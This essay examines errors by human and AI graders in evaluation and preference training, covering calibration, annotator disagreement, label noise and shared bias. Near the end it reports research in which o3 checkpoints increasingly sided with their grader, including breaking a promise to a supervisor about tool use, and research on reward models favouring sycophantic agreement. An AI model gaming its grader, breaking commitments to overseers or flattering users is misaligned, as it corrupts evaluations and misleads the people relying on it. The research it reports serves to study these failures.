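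Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether people or models show more halo. The same people had halo correlations between 0.00 and 0.26 when the analysis covered only their own scores, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it included the models' scores. The index varies too much with the method of calculation to settle the question.

In a test on six cheap models, separate calls reduced the median halo correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. One model did not improve, however, and the method needed five times as many calls.

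### Calibration on human-marked essays

The simplest repair for severity is to have people mark a small sample, find the model's average difference from them, and correct all its other scores by that amount. Sunkavalli tried this on essays outside the sample. The figures are averages across the models:

| Correction | Typical error, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average difference, from 10 essays | 167 |
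| Average difference, from 30 essays | 162 |
| Average difference, from 100 essays | 160 |
| Average difference and spread, from 100 essays | 154 |

Correcting with ten essays gave most of the benefit, but no correction came close to removing the error. The remaining error was mostly disagreement about particular essays, together with errors in the human scores. For Nova Lite, correcting the average with 100 essays cut wrongful fails from 56% of all essays to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. That still left about a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

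Calibration works better for comparing groups. If a school had switched graders from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average score would have dropped by 133 points with no change in its pupils' writing. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed that false drop on average, and the remaining error was at most 13 points in 95% of trials.

The exact figures may not apply to other graders. Sunkavalli worked alone, used one platform, and tested no model as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A strict limit on reply length prevented the models from reasoning in writing before they gave a score. The human ENEM scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their markers, so how harsh the models were in absolute terms is uncertain, though the gaps between models don't depend on those scores. Sunkavalli also designed the calibration tests after seeing the main results. But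 the audit cost only about $460 in model use, so a developer could afford to repeat it on a current grader.

### Cases that are hard for people and for models

Calibration can't fix disagreement about particular essays, but a developer who could predict it could send those cases to people. In October 2026, Cong and colleagues tested whether people and models have trouble with the same cases. They had 17 small open-weight models rate the 1,600 news summaries that eight people had already rated, on the same four qualities. They fitted a Rasch model to each group's ratings and called a case hard if its ratings were far from the Rasch model's predictions.

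People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert raters and the seven largest models. But how hard a case was for people barely correlated with how hard it was for models (0.09 in both comparisons).

The difference was greatest for two of the qualities. Judging consistency, which means checking a summary's claims against the article, was hard for the models in 74.7% of cases and for people in 50.8%. Judging coherence was hard for the models in 34.8% of cases and for people in 57.3%.

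The correlation of 0.09 probably exaggerates the mismatch. Ratings from three or eight people give only a rough measure of how hard a case is, and errors in that measure pull the correlation towards zero, just as errors in human marks do. The models were also small (at most 14 billion parameters), and larger ones may be better at checking facts. Still, the pattern for consistency suggests that developers shouldn't use disagreement among annotators to decide which cases a model can handle alone. Cong and colleagues used a classifier to predict which cases were easy for people but hard for models from features such as length and the number of digits, but it did only modestly better than chance.

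### Self-preference

All the essays in Sunkavalli's audit came from students, so the audit couldn't detect self-preference, a grader's tendency to favour its own output. A model that chooses its own answer may be right, so a test of self-preference needs an independent judgement of quality. One could come from the research group Epoch AI, which tested models on its own staff's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. So a model that preferred its own output on those tasks to acceptable staff work would usually be choosing the worse work.

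In an earlier round of the project, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a graph cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters grade the same stories. Character affected the scores, but the graders favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. A model's bias towards similar models may be weaker than its bias towards its own work, though.

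Even a modest bias can decide a close comparison. Suppose two models are equally good, but one of them is also the grader and adds 0.4 to its own answers' scores. By the logistic formula for preference labels, it will choose its own answer 60% of the time. Shuffling the answers won't help, because the grader favors its own answer in any position. A high rate of agreement with people won't help either if the developer measured it on other models' answers. The developer would have to measure agreement separately on the grader's own answers, or use a grader from another company.

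### Ofqual's requirements

*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, states that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity. An exam board would also need evidence that the marks reflect the skills the examination is meant to test, and that the system is fair to different groups of candidates. This evidence would have to come from the particular qualification, which fits Sunkavalli's finding that severity changes with the rubric and its wording. The board would also have to decide whether the system should reproduce human marking, flaws included, or improve on it, in which case perfect agreement with human marks would mean the system had failed.

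As of that paper, a board that used AI as the sole marker would break Ofqual's rules, which require human judgement in marking decisions. The eAA, a trade body for electronic assessment, replied that human markers also tire, drift and mark inconsistently, and argues that the test should be whether AI makes the existing process more accurate and consistent. That comparison is fair, but an examiner who marked as harshly as some of Sunkavalli's models would miss most of the seeds and have to stop marking.

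Ofqual encourages exam boards to explore using AI to check human marking. A constant difference in severity between the model and the human markers does little harm in this use, because a board can subtract it and send the scripts with the largest remaining gaps to a senior examiner. Some of those gaps will be the model's mistakes, which take up the senior examiner's time but don't change a candidate's mark.

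## When disagreement is not error

An examination board that sends a disputed script to a senior examiner assumes that the script has one correct mark. Developers assume something similar when they treat disagreement between annotators as a measure of bad labels. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Competent graders often give the same piece of work different grades.
2. Every piece of work has one correct grade.
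3. So whenever two graders differ, at least one of them is wrong, and labels on which graders often differ must contain many errors.

More than a century of evidence supports step 1, but the conclusion also needs step 2. Without step 2, the labels are still unreliable in the technical sense that another grader might not reproduce them, but the graders may not have made any mistakes.

Edgeworth defines the true mark as an average, which makes step 2 true by definition. But suppose half of all competent examiners give an essay 14 for its originality, and the other half give it 10 because of its loose structure. The true mark is then 12, which no examiner gave, although none of them misread anything.

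Rhead and colleagues, writing for Ofqual, accept that some responses may have legitimate marks other than the definitive one, and that the boards' systems don't capture them. They also point out that if examiners most often give a seed a different mark, the definitive mark may be wrong. Step 2 is safe for an arithmetic sum but doubtful for a long essay.

### Four ways to get a split vote

Suppose two annotators compare answers A and B and pick different ones. This can happen in at least four ways.

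A user asks how many grams there are in 2.5 kilograms. Answer A gives 2,500 and answer B gives 250. The annotator who chose B misread a number or clicked the wrong button, and the three-step argument applies fully to this slip.

In a real example from *Diverging Preferences*, another user tells a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server's strengths in the first person, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. Annotators may prefer the description if they imagine a playful user, or the command prompt if they imagine a programmer. The task is underspecified, like the medical questions with missing context that divided physicians, and one more sentence from the user would probably resolve the disagreement.

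A third user's father has dementia and keeps asking for his wife, who died last year. Answer A advises gently telling him the truth each time, while Answer B advises comforting him and changing the subject. Two annotators can agree about what is likely to happen and still disagree about whether honesty matters more than sparing him grief. More detail might not settle the disagreement, because they have different values.

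A user types "Hello". Answer A is "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and answer B is "Hello! What can I do for you?" An annotator who has to pick one may choose A today and B next week because they have no settled preference.

In all four cases, a developer sees one vote for A and one for B, but each needs a different response. The developer should correct the slip, clarify the database request, record both views on the dementia question, and either leave out the greetings or count them as a tie. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and "signal" for disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experience. The greetings fit neither description well. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, also distinguishes systematic from random variation, which helps separate the greetings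 from the dementia question.

*Diverging Preferences* tries to estimate how common different causes of disagreement are. Its researchers studied examples from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, on which annotators had disagreed. They listed answer length as a cause in 38% of the MultiPref examples and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, an underspecified task in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

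That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement afterwards. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. Length is the obvious explanation for a disagreement between annotators, but the real cause could be that one of them wasn't paying attention. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

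### Schools of thought among essay readers

An older study of essays gives better evidence of lasting differences in what graders value. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers did not try to make them agree, because they wanted to see how people grade when nobody controls their standards.

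Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, but with 53 readers, a few eccentric grades are enough to produce that result. The median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is more informative. It implies that two readers would agree on which of two papers was better about 60% of the time.

The researchers then looked for readers whose grades rose and fell together. If the grades of readers 1 and 2 correlate at 0.6, those of readers 3 and 4 do too, and every other pair correlates at 0.2, the four readers probably form two groups with different priorities. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for such patterns among all the readers at once, found five "schools of thought". *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the qualities they stressed as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. Profession doesn't seem to explain the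 schools, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

Chance can also produce groups. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, found three weak groups among 20 readers of 38 essays and warned that they might be accidental. Even if two readers' opinions are unrelated, their scores on 38 essays will typically show a correlation of about 0.16, positive or negative, by chance. With 300 papers that falls to about 0.06, so the five schools found in 1961 are more believable.

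In the 1961 study, however, more than half of the variability in grades came from random error or from preferences unique to individual readers. The readers also shared a substantial core of agreement about which papers were good.

A difference in priorities can also be an error if someone has already set the priorities. If a mark scheme gives spelling 5 marks out of 100, a reader who fails an original essay for its spelling is wrong by that scheme. Setting the priorities in a detailed mark scheme can make step 2 nearly true. According to Haswell, however, Diederich intended the grading scale he later built from the five qualities as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences, not to give a paper a single score.

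### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, hardly correlated at all. He called such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, apply this idea to the labels that train language models, and distinguish four kinds of response:

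- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes and stays fairly stable over time and under rewording.
- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but has to answer.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording can change it.
- A measurement artifact comes from the procedure, for example when annotators misunderstand the task or take "helpful" to mean different things.

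Survey researchers have found that offering a "don't know" option changes the pattern of answers considerably. HelpSteer3-Preference did not allow ties, so pairs like the two greetings would have produced non-attitudes, which are opinions reported by people who don't actually hold one.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets, including PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies. They found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the prompt and reply were identical. They classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is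 a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 cases, but this is little evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers had selected cases in which the score changed. A change in score also doesn't show which category a case belongs to, so the researchers relied on the content. They counted a change as a non-attitude if there was little to have an opinion about, and as a constructed preference if two standards could plausibly conflict.

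In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, though this figure comes from only three pairs of requests. One annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request about maximising its output. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a constructed preference, but the annotator may have pictured a saboteur in one case and an engineer in the other.

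They also found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so the researchers concluded that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient. The scale could produce some of this difference. An annotator who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't contradict an earlier rating by 15 points, however carelessly they work. A developer who filtered out inconsistent annotators might therefore be removing the lenient ones rather than the careless ones.

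### What is lost when one answer wins

An annotator can have a settled opinion and still find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice doesn't show. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. A reward target that keeps only "1957" leaves out "1963", which many people in Sabah or Sarawak might prefer.

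In one study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and could accept any number of them. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the answers were each accepted by a majority. Choosing only the most accepted answer would have discarded the other answers with majority support. It would also have made answers in position A look much stronger than those in position C, with 57 wins against 14, although A answers had majority support on 79 prompts and C answers on 73.

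The 79% figure can't show that participants agreed about which answers were acceptable. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have reached a majority on about 80% of prompts. Ties may also explain part of A's apparent dominance, since 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer and a tie-breaking rule determined the winner.

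The result for individuals is more convincing. In 225 of 321 judgements (70%), a participant accepted more than one answer to the same prompt. Twenty people can't represent Malaysia, but this is direct evidence that a forced choice would have hidden part of what these participants thought.

### Checking a model grader when two verdicts are reasonable

Forced choices also cause trouble when developers test a model grader against people. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking graders for every rating they consider reasonable. Suppose many people and two model graders, each called many times, judge whether one comment is toxic:

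| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Says "toxic" if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Model grader 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Model grader 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

Grader 1's judgments of which verdicts are reasonable match people's exactly. But when it rates both reasonable and must choose one, it chooses "toxic" four times in five, while people do so only once in five. Grader 2 never rates both verdicts reasonable, but its forced choices match people's perfectly, so the usual test would select it. That would be the wrong choice for a developer who wants to remove any comment that most people think could reasonably be called toxic. This comment meets that standard, since 80% of people find the label reasonable, but only grader 1 would remove it.

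Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as graders of toxicity, and report that the one chosen by common methods performed 34% worse than the one their method chose. The exact figure depends on assumptions. Raters had to pick one verdict even when both seemed reasonable, so the method has to estimate how they chose in those cases. It also assumes that all raters are equally prone to lapses of attention. Guerdan and colleagues also describe a simpler remedy, a "maybe" option for raters who find both verdicts reasonable.

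### The case for a single grade

A student who applies to university needs one grade. An admissions office could not use "B or D, depending on what the reader values", and candidates could fairly complain if their results depended on their examiner's school of thought. Similarly, a reward model usually gives each answer a single number.

These are good reasons to settle on one grade, but they don't show that every other grade was a mistake. A board can set its priorities in advance and apply them to everyone, and a developer can decide that its chatbot will put honesty first and say so publicly. Either can also record how far graders differed. Gaudeau (2025), in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, points out that two essays with the same average mark can deserve different levels of confidence. Marks of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as marks of 3, 3 and 3. *Diverging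 Preferences* describes reward models that predict a range of scores instead of one and were better than standard models at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. The developer still has to decide what the chatbot should do about a disputed pair.

Describing disagreement as pluralism can also excuse careless work. A company whose annotators clicked at random could describe the resulting splits as a diversity of values. Hartog and Rhodes's 14 history examiners changed 44% of their verdicts on a second reading, so they were plainly not each applying a firm philosophy of history. Anyone who attributes a split to values should have evidence beyond the split itself.

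### Tests that separate the cases

Four tests can provide such evidence. The table gives the result that each kind of disagreement should usually produce.

| | The same annotator judges again | Annotators give reasons | Someone clarifies the task | The same groups form on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects the choice | The reason doesn't fit the choice | Little change | No |
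| Underspecified task | Often repeats the choice | Different assumptions about the request | Disagreement shrinks | Only if people keep making the same assumptions |
| Difference of values | Repeats the choice | Same facts, different priorities | Disagreement remains | Yes |
| No settled preference | Changes about half the time | Vague or invented | Little change | No |

An annotator who makes a mistake on 10% of judgements will give different answers to about 18% of repeated pairs, while one with no preferences will do so on about 50%. But Ghafouri and colleagues warn that repeating pairs can't reveal that annotators consistently interpret a criterion differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will look reliable.

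Stated reasons could expose that difference, but people will give reasons for choices they never made. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a method called choice blindness. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per worker, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. In 91% of these 200 cases, the explanation did not mention the swap. One worker chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

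Some workers may have noticed the swaps and said nothing, since the 40% who showed some awareness included nine who never objected at the time but described the trick afterwards. Wu treats the result as evidence that the preferences themselves are unstable, but the experiment mainly casts doubt on the workers' explanations, because they chose before the swap and did not choose again. Reasons that annotators write with both answers in view may be more trustworthy.

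Model graders' explanations need similar care. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, although six models still almost always objected.

Clarifying the task works best on questions of fact. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a project in which two experts judged whether texts were factually consistent, then discussed every case where they differed. Kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851. That suggests many of the differences were slips or misunderstandings, but one expert may sometimes have given way to the other, and the second figure no longer measures independent agreement. New annotators working from the clarified instructions would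 be a better test. Clarification can also hide a difference of values. If the developer tells annotators that honesty always comes first, they will agree about the father with dementia because the developer has decided the question for them.

To test for stable groups, a developer can sort annotators by their choices on half of the items and check whether the groups predict choices on the other half. For example, people who favoured honesty in the dementia case might also favour blunt comments on a bad novel. Groups that arose by chance, as Torgerson and Green feared theirs had, would fail. The test needs many judgements from each annotator, but the average HelpSteer3-Preference annotator contributed only about 19 of the published labels.

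Groups of annotators who judge consistently can also be wrong. Annotators who trust confident prose may choose the same false answer twice, give sincere reasons for it and favour similar answers elsewhere. Their disagreement with more sceptical annotators would look like a difference of values unless someone checked the facts.

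## What grader error does to a trained model and to a benchmark score

Annotators can disagree without either being mistaken, but some labels are wrong. If annotators err independently, the wrong labels mostly weaken what a model learns from its labels, but if they all make the same mistakes, the model learns something false.

### Random errors and the learned gap

Assume for now that every comparison has a right answer, and that each annotator independently gets a proportion e of them wrong. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

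agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

For the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, e is 0.16, the one label in six mentioned earlier.

Suppose graders compare many pairs of answers, one with sources and one without, and the answer with sources is the right choice 90% of the time. If random slips reverse 20% of the labels, the share favouring sources falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. By the logistic formula for preference labels, a 90% share corresponds to a score gap of 2.20 and a 74% share to a gap of 1.05. The reward model still scores answers with sources higher, but by about half as much as it should.

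The order survives as long as slips reverse fewer than half of the labels, but large gaps shrink more than small ones:

| True share | Share after 20% flips | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The gaps shrink unevenly, so an answer that nearly everyone should reject ends up only a little further behind than one that most people should reject. A developer can't correct this by weakening the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, because that would work only if every gap shrank by the same proportion.

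A developer who knows the flip rate can recover the 0.90 by calculating (0.74 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training loss that uses the same correction, and puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. The division also magnifies chance variation. For a close pair, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels for the same precision at a 20% flip rate, and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50%, the divisor is zero, so the correction is impossible however many labels the developer collects.

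### Experiments with flipped labels

Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the public preference data from Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants. Wu then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 other comparisons. The average gap between the scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion.

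Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on the test comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, although the reward model now ranked 11% of pairs in the opposite order from the original model. Some of those reversals would probably have occurred anyway, because two training runs on the same labels seldom produce identical models.

If errors are independent and evenly spread, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers means that about a quarter of the original labels were already wrong. Flipping a tenth of the labels at random would then raise the error rate by only about five percentage points, from about 25% to 30%. The test labels presumably contain similar errors, so even a perfect reward model would score only about 75%.

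Random flips also raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped, even though the flips did not favour long answers. A likely explanation is that a model can learn a simple preference for length from a weak signal, but needs better evidence to learn what makes an answer relevant or accurate.

To see how this would affect a chatbot's output, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then picked the answer that each reward model scored highest. When half the labels had been flipped, the chosen answers were no better than answers picked at random. Yet the top score rose as the number of candidates grew, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of four even when the scores are unrelated to quality. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady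 improvement. Wu judged the answers with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the experiment doesn't show directly what people would have thought of them.

### When errors cluster on close pairs

Researchers usually test robustness by flipping the preference labels on a fixed share of randomly chosen answer pairs, a protocol that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as standard. Real annotators rarely prefer the wrong answer to an easy sum, but they may guess between two competent poems. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the chance of a flip depend on the content and on how the two answers relate.

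We can't tell from the agreement rate which pattern a dataset has. Annotators with a uniform 16% error rate would agree 73% of the time, but so would annotators who were always right on 46% of pairs and guessed on the other 54%. In the second case, 27% of labels would be wrong. If every label on an easy pair favoured A, a correction for a uniform 16% flip rate would then put the true share favouring A at an impossible 124%.

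If annotators guess between two equally good poems, their guesses do no harm, because evenly split labels train the reward model to score the poems equally, as it should. But if one of two medical answers contains a subtle error that annotators can't spot, evenly split labels train the reward model to score the answers equally despite the error. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a simulation in which more ambiguous labels produced a reward model that performed worse on clean test data.

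Wu also found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage than the same number of errors on clear ones. However, the experiment reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas annotators who guess are wrong only half the time, so it probably overstates the harm from guessing. It better models annotators who consistently prefer the worse answer in close cases.

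### Are 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF wrong?

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues estimated the noise in five public datasets. They used Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags labels conflicting with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
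| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The figure for HH-RLHF probably doesn't mean that annotators chose the wrong answer in 39% of comparisons. The 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 training comparisons, and Pan and colleagues' method scores answers one at a time, so they seem to have treated each "chosen" or "rejected" answer as a separate sample. But those labels are relative to the other answer in the pair. An annotator can rightly reject an answer that deserves 4 out of 5 because the other deserves 5, or rightly choose one that deserves 2 because the other deserves 1. A classifier that sees each answer alone may contradict both labels.

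This would also explain the pattern in the table, where the two datasets with very high rates record choices between answers and the other three record scores for single answers. The low rates don't prove accuracy either, because if all annotators reward confident mistakes, the classifier will learn that pattern and flag nothing.

Other methods give lower figures for HH-RLHF. In *RLTHF* (2025), 25% of the labels conflicted with a model's judgments, and training on the reversed labels gave better results than training on the originals. That suggests many of the reversals were corrections, though some may have replaced a defensible preference with the model's own. Agreement of 63% implies an error rate between about 25% and 37%, depending on how much the errors cluster on the same pairs, provided annotators do at least as well as guessing on every pair. Wu's 50 online workers matched the existing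 labels only 56% of the time. If the workers and the original annotators were equally error-prone, about a third of the labels were wrong. All these calculations assume that every comparison has a right answer. If some don't, fewer of the labels are mistakes.

### Why shared bias is worse

Suppose answer A is correct but plain, and answer B is wrong but confident. A deserves a score 0.5 higher, but annotators who trust confident prose add 1 to B's score. They will choose B about 62% of the time. A developer can estimate that share to within about ten percentage points with 100 labels and about one point with 10,000, so the extra labels make the developer more certain of the wrong preference.

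Training can then exaggerate the bias. Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in wording, and the bonus for confidence is again 1. Annotators choose the confident version 73% of the time. Under the standard training objective, the ideal model's odds of writing the confident version are e^(1/β) times the starting model's, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model writes the two versions equally often, the ideal model writes the confident one 88% of the time when β is 0.5 and 98% of the time when β is 0.25.

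Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested this by deliberately introducing a bias. They signed chatbot answers with first names that signalled a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured certain names by about 1 on the same scale. Then they trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit preference labels without a separate reward model. The model was equally likely to use either kind of name before training, and afterwards it gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96.

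Their remedy, which estimates a bias for each annotator, removed 81% to 95% of the shift. This test favored the remedy because the simulated annotators voted according to the formula it assumes. With real annotators from the MultiPref dataset, it removed about half of the increase in length that DPO had caused.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes can't reveal a bias that all annotators share. Suppose length adds nothing to an answer's quality, but one annotator favours long answers by 1.5 and another by 0.5. The votes would be the same if length really added 0.5 and the annotators' biases were 1 and 0. The votes show that the two biases differ by 1, but someone has to decide how much length adds. That decision is easy for a signature, since a name can't improve an answer, but harder for length, because some long answers are better for being long.

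Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced such preferences from real training data to reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons where only one answer used a list or similar structure, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then rewrote answers to change one feature at a time, and the reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time.

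A reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so even a tiny bonus for lists will decide every comparison in which nothing else differs. The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models gave structure more weight than the annotators did. People also liked the structured versions in these tests. The evidence is stronger for vagueness and jargon, where the models' choices conflicted with the majority of three human judges more than half the time. The average conflict across five features fell only from 39.4% to 32.5% after the models were trained on extra examples in which the exaggerated version loses.

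Agreement with users' mistakes is a more serious case. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically that a preference for agreement shared by labelers can enter the reward even with unlimited labels. They also tested public reward models on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

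The experiment shows that a tilted reward changes behaviour, but not that annotators' bias caused the tilt. Shapira and colleagues suggest checking whether bias is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on LM Arena. They expect it to be, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. A developer could test this by having both the prompt writers and independent annotators label the same answers.

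### When a large noisy dataset is enough

Developers have nevertheless trained useful models, such as InstructGPT, on labels that people often disagreed about. A reward model learns from thousands of similar comparisons together, so it can pick up a preference that no single label establishes. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, after training on HelpSteer2 with half the labels replaced by random ones. With entirely random labels, it scored 0.532, close to guessing. Its scores on safety questions held up well under heavy noise, probably because the right choice is clearer on those questions.

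This defence of noisy data is sound if every kind of comparison that matters has enough labels and most of them are right. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons may contain only 20 about a particular drug interaction. If each of those 20 labels has a 60% chance of being right, most of them will be wrong 13% of the time, and they will split evenly another 12% of the time. The other 99,980 labels help only as far as they concern similar questions.

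The same reasoning applies to cheap labels from a model grader. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives how much weight a developer should give them. Suppose the developer wants to estimate a quantity from 100 human labels, each with an error variance of 1, or from an unlimited number of model labels with a constant bias of 0.1. The human average and the model average each have a squared error of 0.01, and an even mixture of the two halves it to 0.005. With 1,000 human labels, the squared error of the human average falls to 0.001, and the model labels should get 9% of the weight. The calculation treats human labels as unbiased, so it can't correct a bias that people and the model share.

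### Models that learn to side with their grader

In the cases so far, the model has absorbed a grader's preferences without knowing what a grader is. A more capable model may learn that something scores its answers and adapt its behaviour to what it believes will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-aligned one, so reward-seeking is difficult to detect.

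The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks to give them false beliefs about who preferred which style of computer code. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style and users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy used the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader, because a general liking for one style would push both copies toward the same style.

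The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the models' preference changed comparatively little between versions.

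In the clearest example, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted finished tasks. An early version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

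The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the trend was weaker and less certain on two of its four main coding tests. The graders in the documents were automatic code graders, so the study doesn't show that errors in human labels cause reward-seeking. But reward-seeking would make such errors more dangerous. Ordinary training moves a model towards a grader's bias only as far as the training examples reveal it, while a reward-seeking model could act on anything it believes about the grader, including a weakness that never came up in training. A test scored by the same grader would count the result as a success.

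### Uncertainty that a benchmark score leaves out

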